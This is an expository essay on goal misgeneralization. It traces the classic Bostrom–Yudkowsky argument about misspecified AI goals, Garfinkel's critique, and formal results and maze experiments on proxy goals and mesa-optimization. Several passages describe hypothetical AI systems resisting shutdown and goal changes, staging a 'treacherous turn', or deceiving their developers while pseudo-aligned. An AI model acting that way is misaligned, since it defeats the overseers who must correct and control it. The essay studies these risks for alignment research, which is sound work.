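# Goal misgeneralization and what it leaves of the classic argument about misspecified AI goals

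## The argument from badly stated goals, and the reply from how AI is trained

The best-known argument that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe is that people who build a very capable system will give it a goal that leaves out something they care about, and the system will pursue that goal at everyone's expense. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked this out in detail from the mid-2000s on. Critics later replied that nobody has to write the whole goal down, because engineers now make AI systems by machine learning, where a system improves through feedback on its behaviour. Defenders answered that feedback covers only the situations that come up in training. A system might learn a goal that matches the intended one in those situations but differs from it elsewhere, and it might pursue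 the learned goal just as skilfully in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and how much of the older conclusion it can support is still an open question.

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined "goal" in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). On his definition, a thing has a goal when the common-sense explanation of its behaviour is that it is trying to accomplish some task. A thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature steady, and a chess program has the goal of winning. The word implies nothing here about consciousness or desire. A system pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal as a means to something else.

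### The four premises

Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two early pioneers of AI, already worried that people would find very sophisticated machines hard to control. Yudkowsky turned the worry into a specific argument in a series of essays, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the longest statement of it. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review essay of the same name, found nearly all of the book's core ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier or contemporary writing, usually in a blunter form. The two men's versions differ in detail and neither man numbered his steps, so any short statement is a reconstruction. This one has four premises:

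- (1) Designers must state a goal for the system, and they will leave something out.
- (2) The system pursues the goal that they stated.
- (3) Most incomplete goals, pursued well enough, call for taking resources and resisting shutdown.
- (4) The error shows too late for anyone to correct it.

If all four are true, a powerful AI with an incompletely stated goal would be catastrophic. That is the classic argument.

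The case for (1) is that human values are complicated and simple goals are easy to build. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and says this system would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Designers who want a more complex goal have to foresee every implication of what they write. According to a commentary on Bostrom's book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), even a minor error in the goal could be enough for disaster if the system has a decisive advantage over everyone else.

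Premise (2) is easiest to see in an example from Bostrom's book. A system has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do that only in roughly the intended way, by answering questions helpfully and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's term for this kind of failure, "perverse instantiation". The system does what its designers asked, but in a destructive way that nobody foresaw.

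People often object that anything clever enough to find the electrodes would also know that the sponsor didn't mean that. Bostrom answers with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could understand perfectly what its designers meant and still have no motive to act on it. Garfinkel criticizes much else in the classic argument but thinks this answer is right.

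The orthogonality thesis gives (2) only limited support, though, because it concerns which minds are possible, and (2) concerns what a real system will do. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to writers who defend the modest claim about possibility and then assume the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relation between intelligence and motivation. Goertzel makes the same complaint about Bostrom and Yudkowsky, saying that arguments that establish how bad the worst case would be often turn, in informal discussion, into arguments that it is likely.

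Premise (3) rests on a second thesis of Bostrom's, *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means. A system whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing the goal, since a later version of itself with a different goal would no longer work for the current one. The standard example is a system told to maximize the output of a paperclip factory. It could make more paperclips with more wealth and matter, and fewer if people switched it off, so it has a reason to acquire resources and to treat those people as a threat. As Yudkowsky put it, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

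Bostrom's official wording of the instrumental convergence thesis covers "a wide range" of final goals, but in the lines leading up to it he writes of almost any goal, and (3) is closer to that broader wording. The difference matters. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

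Bostrom supports (4) with a story. Over some decades, driverless trucks crash less often and military drones hit fewer bystanders as their software gets smarter, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. A research team then tests a far more general system in a sealed environment, sees only good behaviour, and lets it out. The good behaviour was poor evidence of safety, because a weak system with bad goals has every reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to win. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the *treacherous turn*. The turn doesn't have to involve a long deception, since the system in the sponsor example pleases its sponsor in good faith until it is able to think of the electrodes.

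The argument depends heavily on how suddenly a system becomes able to overpower everyone. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, includes the premise that the system can bring all resources on Earth, including people, under its control. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) lists a sharp jump in capabilities as one of three features that distinguish the book's argument. He notes that later writers such as Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a jump but kept the worry about misaligned goals. Without a jump, premise (4) is harder to defend, because a system that could overpower everyone would have many weaker predecessors.

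### A robot that removes dust

None of this mentions how people build AI systems today. Garfinkel remarks that the chapter of *Superintelligence* on giving systems goals has about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning (training by reward). His own example is a good introduction to how it works.

Some engineers want a robot that cleans a house as well as a human cleaner does. They build a simulated house and write a line of code that gives the simulated robot a score: the less dust, the higher the score. This score is the *reward*. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into actions, and in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. At first the policy produces more or less random movements. The learning algorithm runs the simulation again and again, nudges the numbers, and favours the nudges that raise the reward. In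 symbols, it looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{D,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $D$ is the *training distribution*, meaning the range of situations (houses, furniture, kinds of mess) on which the robot trains, with their frequencies. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over those situations. A house that never comes up in $D$ makes no difference to $J$.

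The robot throws away valuable objects because they are dusty and tears open couch cushions to get at the dust inside. It has learned exactly what the reward favoured. The fault is *misspecification*, which means that the reward scores some unwanted behaviour as good. This is a failure of *outer alignment*, the match between the reward and what the designers want. The engineers can try to patch the code with a term for throwing out the right things, but no short piece of code captures what makes an object rubbish. Two other methods don't require anyone to write down what a clean house is. In one, people score the robot's behaviour by hand while a second system learns to predict their scores and takes over the scoring. In the other, a system watches a human cleaner at work and infers what the human cares about.

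Garfinkel's example can be extended to a case where the hand-scoring works and the robot gets the right reward in every simulated house, but everything on the floor in those houses happens to be rubbish. The *intended goal* is to tidy the house as its owner would like, but the *proxy goal* of emptying the floor earns about the same reward in training. The company then sells the robot to a family whose child leaves toys on the floor. This is *distribution shift*, a change that brings situations which were rare or absent in training. If the robot competently puts the toys in the bin, the failure is one of *inner alignment*, the match between the learned goal and the reward, because the reward itself was correct. If it bumps into the toys and gets stuck, that is only a *capability failure*, whatever the robot's goal.

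Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, chose its moves using an evaluation that its programmers had written, so the finished machine contained a stated objective. The sponsor in Bostrom's example faces a machine of this type, but a trained policy need not contain a stated objective. The reward shapes the policy during training, and the developers can then switch the reward off. (The line between training and use is not perfectly sharp, because developers may go on training a system after they release it.) Goertzel describes Bostrom and Yudkowsky as viewing intelligent systems as "reward-maximizers", a phrase that blurs the distinction between having been shaped by reward and aiming at it.

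### Garfinkel's reply

The 2020 interview contains the most developed version of the critics' case. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel says he recorded the interview about a year before its release, and that its longest part explains why he no longer finds the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He adds that he still regards AI safety as a high-priority field.

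Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that real engineers don't develop a system's abilities separately from its goals. One of his main targets is the picture in which some people make AI systems smarter while others try to find out how to give them good goals, and disaster follows if the smart systems arrive first. Yudkowsky's frequent example, how to get an extremely superintelligent system to move a strawberry onto a plate without blowing up the world, assumes that the superintelligence exists before it is given a goal. In a thermostat, the metal strip that expands with heat and cuts the current provides both the "goal" and the ability to achieve it. Deep Blue's rules and search procedures made it act as if it was trying to win and also made it good at winning. A reinforcement learning system starts out behaving too randomly for it to be useful to ascribe a goal to it, then gets its goals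 and its competence from the same feedback.

The same reasoning applies to the dust robot. No sensible team would accidentally train a dust minimizer all the way to superintelligence, because they would see it ripping up couches in simulation while it was still barely competent. Making the robot smarter would not fix it, because the team lacks a way to convey what they want. Until someone supplies one, they have nothing that anyone would put in a house. So better methods of conveying goals, which safety researchers work on, are a bottleneck for useful products as well. Garfinkel draws the fairly modest conclusion that there is no outside deadline for finishing the work on goals, which somewhat "turns down the urgency knob".

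Garfinkel has a separate objection to (2), or at least to the thought experiments that make it vivid. In those stories, a system takes an English sentence and carries it out literally and single-mindedly. He has trouble seeing what sort of training would produce such a system. If developers train it on records of people responding to requests, the people in the records respond sensibly. If they train it on human ratings, the raters will presumably give sensible readings of a request high marks and literal-minded ones low marks.

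Howie Lempel, the interviewer, asked whether the house-cleaning case works only because it is so narrow. Garfinkel thought not, because generality comes in degrees, and one can keep adding tasks (shopping, email, even planning a military invasion) without reaching a point where skills develop separately from goals. This may be true, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. The dust minimizer is harmless mainly because a torn couch is easy to see, and much less because its goals and skills developed together. Garfinkel more or less grants this when he turns to city planning, an example he takes from Christiano. Neither a hand-written reward nor imitation of a hundred well-planned cities would produce a usable city planner, so developers would need better ways to convey goals here too. But those methods might improve only enough to make the system's plans look like a competent planner's, with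 faults too subtle for anyone to notice. He calls this an "unhappy valley". If that's right, the bottleneck ensures that a system's goals will be good enough to satisfy the people who check its work, and how safe that makes the system depends on how well they can check.

*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, which accompanies two recorded talks for an AI safety reading group, argues that a number of the arguments Garfinkel criticizes do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The evidence is mixed on whether Bostrom and Yudkowsky separated goals from skills in the way Garfinkel criticizes. Bostrom warns in a footnote that it might not be easy to give a superintelligent agent a goal that respects humans "even if we knew how to construct the intelligence part". This wording suggests that developers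 could build the intelligence first and set the goal afterward, but Bostrom does not argue there that they will.

### The process orthogonality thesis

Garfinkel called the disputed assumption the *process orthogonality thesis*, the claim that making a system capable and giving it goals are independent processes. Garfinkel accepts Bostrom's similarly named thesis. One can believe that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and still deny that any realistic way of building AI would let people develop its intelligence and its goal separately.

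Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the idea more precise in 2021 by applying it to particular processes for developing intelligent, goal-directed systems. In his version, the thesis is true of a process if one subprocess builds in the intelligence and another builds in the goals, and if developers could vary the output of either one a great deal without much effect on how well the other works. The two subprocesses may run at the same time. The thesis can therefore be true of one way of building AI and false of another.

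In a bare search program, you can change the goal without changing the skill. Monte Carlo tree search, a method for playing games, samples many possible continuations from the current position and prefers the moves that lead to good results. The search supplies the skill, and the scores for the possible outcomes supply the goal. If you flip the sign of every score, the program plays skilfully to lose. Deep Blue's goal and skill were harder to separate, because its designers guided its search with many rules of thumb specific to winning at chess. They would have had to change these rules to make it play intelligently for any other goal. Ordinary training by reward ties goal and skill together even more closely. If the reward sets a very simple task, the system never acquires complex skills, so the choice of goal limits how intelligent it can become. And if the training data are too limited,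 there are some goals that no reward will instil.

Ngo also described two kinds of training where the thesis comes closer to the truth. One starts with *pretraining*, in which a system gains broad abilities by learning to predict a very large collection of text. Developers then use examples or rewards to specify what it should aim at. Companies build large language models in roughly this order. Perhaps the first stage mostly determines the system's abilities and the second mostly determines its goals, in which case the thesis is mostly true of such systems. Ngo treated this as an open empirical question, since the first stage may also shape goals and the second may add skills.

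His other case is a planner with a separate reward model. The planner predicts the outcomes of various plans, and the reward model, which the developers have trained on its own, scores those outcomes. In principle, the developers could swap one reward model for another, much as one can flip the scores in a tree search. But the reward model has to be able to interpret the planner's internal representation of an outcome, which gives the developers a strong reason to train the two together. If they do, goals and skills are again hard to separate.

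The pretraining case somewhat weakens Garfinkel's reply. He argued that there was no deadline because nobody gets a highly capable system until they know how to convey goals to it. But pretraining produces much of the capability before anybody has begun work on the goals, which is somewhat like Yudkowsky's superintelligence waiting for its instructions about the strawberry. The commercial half of the reply holds up better, because a company still has little to sell until the second stage works well enough to please its customers.

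Even if the thesis fails, AI could still be dangerous. If goals and skills always arise together, then, as Ngo pointed out, the danger depends on which goals tend to arise in the processes that are best at producing skill, and those goals could be bad.

### The premises restated

Garfinkel himself describes how the argument comes back. He told Lempel and colleagues that even if goals and skills are entangled, a system could have goals that look the same as the intended ones within some narrow environment, and the subtle differences could become important when the environment changes. The skill and the goal both formed under feedback from the training distribution, where two goals that call for the same actions get the same feedback. For example, the robot that empties floors would pass every test that exposes the robot that hunts for dust.

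At the time of the recording, about a year before the interview came out, Garfinkel saw little of it in practice. When developers took a system outside its training distribution, the result was mostly a capability failure. A self-driving car trained on good roads might veer off an icy one, and a program trained to complete English sentences would probably do badly on a Spanish one. He knew that researchers, particularly at MIRI, had begun to argue that more sophisticated systems might stay competent in a new environment but pursue a different goal there. He admitted that he didn't properly understand why one should expect this, and he thought that if the problem was real, people would see mild cases well before a catastrophic one.

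With this in view, the first two premises become:

- (1′) Designers reward good behaviour in the situations they train on.
- (2′) The system learns one of several goals that fit those situations.

Premises (3) and (4) are unchanged, and the four premises together make up the restated argument. Premise (1) was a prediction that designers would make a mistake, whereas (1′) is close to a description of normal practice, on the generous assumption that designers get the rewards right. The city planner example is a reminder that they may get them wrong, but the restated argument should work even if they make no mistake.

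The argument now depends mostly on (2′), and replacing (2) with it strengthens the argument in one way and weakens it in another. A careful colleague could have read the stated goal "make the sponsor happy" and might have spotted what was missing. Nobody wrote the learned goal down, and good behaviour in training can't show which of the goals that fit the training situations the system has. However, any goal that fits those situations has to produce good behaviour in all of them, and a wish to turn the planet into paperclips would be unlikely to do that unless the system was already hiding it.

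So premise (3) keeps its wording but now has to be true of the goals that come out of training. Bostrom and Yudkowsky supported it with examples of goals that somebody might carelessly write down, and Garfinkel doubts that we can learn much about trained goals by counting possible ones. Premise (4) has changed in a similar way. A system with a misgeneralized goal can pass its tests without concealing anything, because the difference between its goal and the intended one doesn't show until it meets a situation that its developers left out.

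## Why reward in training leaves the learned goal open

Premise (2′), that the system learns one of several goals that fit the training situations, rests on the limited information a reward carries. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which developers train a system to find its way through mazes, rewarding it with 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In the training mazes, every door is red and nothing else is. The developers want a system that goes to doors, but one that goes to red things would earn the same reward.

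Suppose the developers train the system twice, with the same mazes, starting network and random numbers. In one run they reward it for reaching doors, and in the other for reaching anything red. At every step the reward is the same in both runs. The learning algorithm uses only these rewards and the system's observations and actions, so it makes the same adjustments in both runs and produces identical policies. The system's behavior in a maze with blue doors therefore doesn't depend on which of the two goals the developers rewarded. More generally, two rewards that agree everywhere in the training distribution $D$ give every policy the same value of $J(\pi)$, regardless of the length of training or the size of the network.

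The policy still acts in the new maze, because a neural network returns an output for any image, familiar or not. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case. Training selects the settings $\theta$ of a network $f_\theta$ by a score $s(f_\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$ on the training data. Two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both score well on those data but produce different behavior on the test data. Which one training selects depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and partly on *inductive bias*, a learning method's tendency to favor some of the solutions that fit its data over others.

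Some of the settings that fit the training mazes would produce no sensible behaviour among blue doors. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two conditions for a system to pursue the wrong goal competently. The training environment must be varied enough for the system to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not elsewhere. They think almost any real task meets both conditions. But the conditions are necessary, not sufficient, because the learning method might favour the intended goal anyway.

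### A proof that good feedback is no guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the point about red doors into a theorem. They write $S$ for the set of distributions that the developers can train on, $U$ for the training objective, and $\tilde U$ for some other objective. Training is *ambiguous* between the two objectives if the same policies are best for both on every distribution in $S$:

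$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_\sigma[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_\sigma[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S$$

The other objective *substantially diverges* from $U$ if there is some distribution on which every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if it produces the best possible policy on each of them. Their Definition 9 then has two parts. An agent misgeneralizes its goal on new distributions $\tilde S$ if

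- it is robustly capable on $S$ with respect to the training objective $U$, and
- it is robustly capable on $\tilde S$ with respect to some other $\tilde U$, while its policies there are very suboptimal with respect to $U$.

Their Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on $S$. If training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof uses an agent that is perfect at $\tilde U$ everywhere. On the training distributions, what is best for $\tilde U$ is also best for $U$, so this agent counts as robustly capable there, and the strategy may output it. But the agent performs very badly on $U$ on the distribution where the objectives diverge.

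The proof is short because the lemma makes a strong assumption, that the learning method is indifferent between all the agents that do well in training. Real learning methods have inductive biases that favour some of these agents over others. Friedl and colleagues allow for this by defining indifference relative to what the developers know. The lemma therefore shows that feedback on behaviour can't by itself assure the developers that they have the right agent. Further assurance has to come from another source, such as knowledge of how the learning method generalizes. The lemma doesn't provide an estimate of how often training produces the wrong agent.

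Their main interest is in getting AI systems to report honestly what they know, and one of their examples shows how hard the ambiguity can be to remove. An agent learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say, and both would earn full reward. The two predictions differ when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The developers could remove the ambiguity about the red doors by painting some doors blue, but here they would need correct labels for code that their engineer can't judge.

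### Ten thousand levels and a coin

Perfect ambiguity is a strict condition, and a large training set may well contain some situations that separate the two goals. An invented example shows why a few of them may not be enough. (It simplifies CoinRun, a video game that Langosco and colleagues used in a real experiment.)

A character in a game earns 1 point for collecting the coin in a level and nothing for missing it. Of 10,000 training levels, 9,900 have the coin at the right-hand end, and the other 100 have it somewhere a character that only runs right won't reach. A policy that seeks the coin collects it every time and averages 1.00. A policy that only runs right averages $9{,}900/10{,}000 = 0.99$. Nobody trains a network until it is exactly optimal, so suppose the developers stop once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible score. Both policies meet that standard. In levels where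 the coin is always off the runner's path, the coin-seeker still averages 1.00 and the runner averages 0.

The 100 unusual levels lower the runner's average by only a hundredth of a point. With a tolerance of 0.02, it would still pass with up to 200 such levels, but no more.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than an amount $C$ short of the best possible score for the true goal. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are distinguishing. Write $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ when levels come from the distribution $\Lambda$. Standard training aims at *maximum expected value*, the highest average score on a fixed training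 distribution. In practice it gets within some tolerance $\varepsilon$, so it may end with any policy for which

$$V(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - \varepsilon$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then by their Theorem 1 at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best score for the true goal. In the coin example, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, so the condition holds. All the deployment levels are distinguishing, so the runner loses the full point.

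Like Lemma 1, this result shows only that training could produce a bad policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias, so a real run might still produce the coin-seeker. The two failures have different causes, though. Perfect optimization would not help with the red doors, but it would rule out the runner in the coin game, because 0.99 is less than 1.00. Training can produce the runner because distinguishing levels are rare and training is also imperfect.

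### Training on the worst levels

That suggests changing what the training optimizes. The *regret* of a policy in a level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best that any policy could do there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

*Minimax expected regret* looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary (in practice, another program) may choose the distribution of levels to make that regret as large as possible:

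$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Under the original mix of levels, the runner's average regret is 0.01. An adversary would give it only the 100 unusual levels, where its regret is 1. The coin-seeker's regret is 0 on any mix. With the same tolerance of 0.02, the runner is ruled out when the adversary chooses the levels, and it would be even if only one of the 10,000 levels had the coin elsewhere.

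Theorem 2 in the same paper makes this general. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score in deployment. The reason is that the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution itself, so the regret there can't exceed the worst case. (This relies on the policy being able to observe which level it is in. It can then in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero.)

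Training for the best worst-case score can't separate the runner from the coin-seeker if one level has its coin walled in, because every policy then has a worst-case score of 0. Using regret instead avoids this problem. No policy could have done better in that level, so the regret there is zero.

Theorem 2 doesn't contradict Lemma 1, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train in distinguishing levels once someone has found them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. These are large assumptions. A maze generator can put the cheese anywhere, but the developers of the code-judging agent have no reliable reward for the cases that matter. The guarantee also covers only the level space, so it gives no protection in situations the simulator can't produce.

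Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple mazes on a 15-by-15 grid, each with a mouse as the character:

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests. Chests normally outnumber keys, and the proxy goal overvalues keys.

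They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the trained mice only in distinguishing levels.

Standard training on a fixed mix of levels led to goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent it. The mice that misgeneralized were still competent, scoring well in ordinary levels and earning plenty of the proxy reward in distinguishing ones. Much longer training helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish, although in theory better optimization should eventually remove the problem.

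Two regret-based methods did better in most cases. One stores levels where the mouse's estimated regret is high and repeatedly trains the mouse on them. The other, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact regret, it did very well in all three mazes, even with the smallest nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried.

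However, the researchers calculated exact regret by solving each maze with a graph algorithm, which is possible for few tasks other than mazes. The general-purpose method estimates the best possible score in a level from the highest score the mouse has achieved there. In Keys and Chests, the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and only 3 chests, and a mouse rarely gets a high score in them by luck. The estimate is therefore too low, so the regret looks small and the adversary passes over these levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training.

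The adversaries in these tests were also much weaker than the one in the theorem. A program that replays levels can't replay a kind of level it has never drawn, so as distinguishing levels became rarer, each method reached a point where the mouse misgeneralized. In the main tests, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. They hope that more capable AI systems will also make more capable adversaries. That is plausible, but the reward would still have to be correct in unusual situations.

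### Telling goal misgeneralization from other failures

Definition 9 requires perfect behaviour, which makes it good for proofs and nearly useless for classifying an actual system. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of behaviour that one can record. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the sequence of situations and actions when a system runs. They ask whether it looks more like the work of an "agent" that optimizes some reward function $R$, or of a "device" $d$ that follows some fixed rule without optimizing anything. They compare two probabilities:

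$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The $\eta$ terms are prior weights for how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone looks at the behaviour. A common choice is to make $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so trajectories with higher reward under $R$ are more probable. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. The same quantities give an estimate of the policy's apparent goal, since the probability of $R$ given the behaviour is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

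Langosco and colleagues tested this definition in a small grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy was an agent if it reliably walked to where the target used to be, and a 0.07 probability if it had memorized one route and moved at random from any other starting point. The formulas therefore separated goal misgeneralization from capability failure in this toy world, but the researchers concede that in large environments sensible priors over goals are hard to choose and the sums quickly become impossible to compute.

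Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more loosely, so that it also covers systems trained without rewards. A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if its developers could tune it to do the task well there much more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does that task well with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They call their account of capability provisional.

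The two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose that in the new levels the coin sits on a ledge that the character cannot reach and could not quickly learn to reach. The character runs right skilfully and scores nothing. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization, because the reward is low and the behaviour looks purposeful. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the character couldn't have collected the coin whatever its goal was. Shah and colleagues' definition seems better if the aim is to identify systems that could have done what their designers wanted.

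Misspecification is easier to separate from goal misgeneralization, at least on paper. As Langosco and colleagues point out, a system with a misspecified reward behaves badly and scores *well* on the reward, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on it. The robot that tears open couches to get at the dust earns a high score. The robot that throws away a child's toys would earn a low one, if the people who scored it in training were there to see it. (This test needs a reward that has a definite and correct value in the new situation, and sometimes there isn't one.)

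Friedl and colleagues' code example can show either a misspecified reward or goal misgeneralization, depending on where the engineer makes mistakes. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in the training labels, an agent that fully maximizes its reward has to copy them, so the reward is misspecified. If the engineer makes mistakes only on code outside the training set, the reward in training was correct, and the agent might or might not copy those mistakes.

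None of the definitions specifies how bad the result must be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to theory that measures AI systems only against the best possible performance, because a system can fall short of that and still be useful. They propose comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. An outcome worse than that baseline is harmful, but the harm can be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase. They measure the degree of harm by how far the outcome has fallen from the baseline towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. A game character that misses its coin is useless but not harmful, so goal misgeneralization in a game is evidence about how learned goals generalize, but not yet about harm.

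### Mesa-optimization

Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the terms inner and outer alignment, were concerned with something narrower than these behavioural definitions cover. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Learning algorithms are optimizers, since they search for network settings that earn a high reward. Most of the networks they produce probably aren't, but a network could learn to do its own search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them. Hubinger and colleagues call this *mesa-optimization* (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it uses to choose is its *mesa-objective*.

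The learning algorithm finds a mesa-objective that performs well in training, but that objective may differ from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the reward on the training data but not in every situation it might meet later. They compare this, only as an analogy, with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains that often pursue other things, as when people decide not to have children.

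Two hypothetical networks playing the game show what internal search adds. One has learned a rule of thumb to keep going right and jump when something is in the way. The other has a model of the level, works out where different sequences of moves would lead, and picks one that ends as far right as possible. The two may behave identically in ordinary levels, and both ignore the coin when it moves. But if the only way to the right starts with a detour to the left, the first gets stuck against a wall, while the second takes the detour.

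Both runners misgeneralize by the standards of Shah and colleagues, who say that a system can do so without representing a goal internally or wanting to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. In their view, a system can misgeneralize without any internal search, and a mesa-optimizer can have the right objective. A mesa-optimizer could also cause trouble within the training distribution, for instance by deceiving its developers.

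### What the argument needs from the word "goal"

If a goal is something an observer infers from behaviour, one can object that it is only the observer's description. On this view, *Superintelligence* is about machines that want things, while researchers have merely found it convenient to describe some game characters as if they did. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces the comparison of agents with devices to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. This is roughly the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only ask how well a description in terms of beliefs and desires fits it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a bottle cap, which trivially has the goal of behaving like a bottle cap because any object "optimizes" for behaving exactly as it does.

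Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a high score on such a measure shows only that a formal model fits the system. They mainly criticize a later definition than the one by Langosco and colleagues, but it is similar. Under this later definition, a mouse has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its moves. They imagine a maze with a black hole in place of the cheese. Every path ends in the hole, so wandering looks the same as heading for it. They also ask how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

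The black hole barely weakens the restated argument, because a "goal" that every possible behaviour achieves gives no one a reason to worry. The more interesting problem of fine description is very close to what premise (2′) already claims. The mouse's behaviour so far fits several goals, which would lead to different behaviour in situations that haven't come up. If someone swaps the cheese for a different piece, the mouse will either go to it or not. Even if there is no deep fact about what the mouse "really" wants, there is a fact about what it would do in a given new situation, and the argument can use that fact instead. Premise (2′) can then be restated without the word "goal", as a prediction that in new situations the system will competently bring about some result its designers didn't intend.

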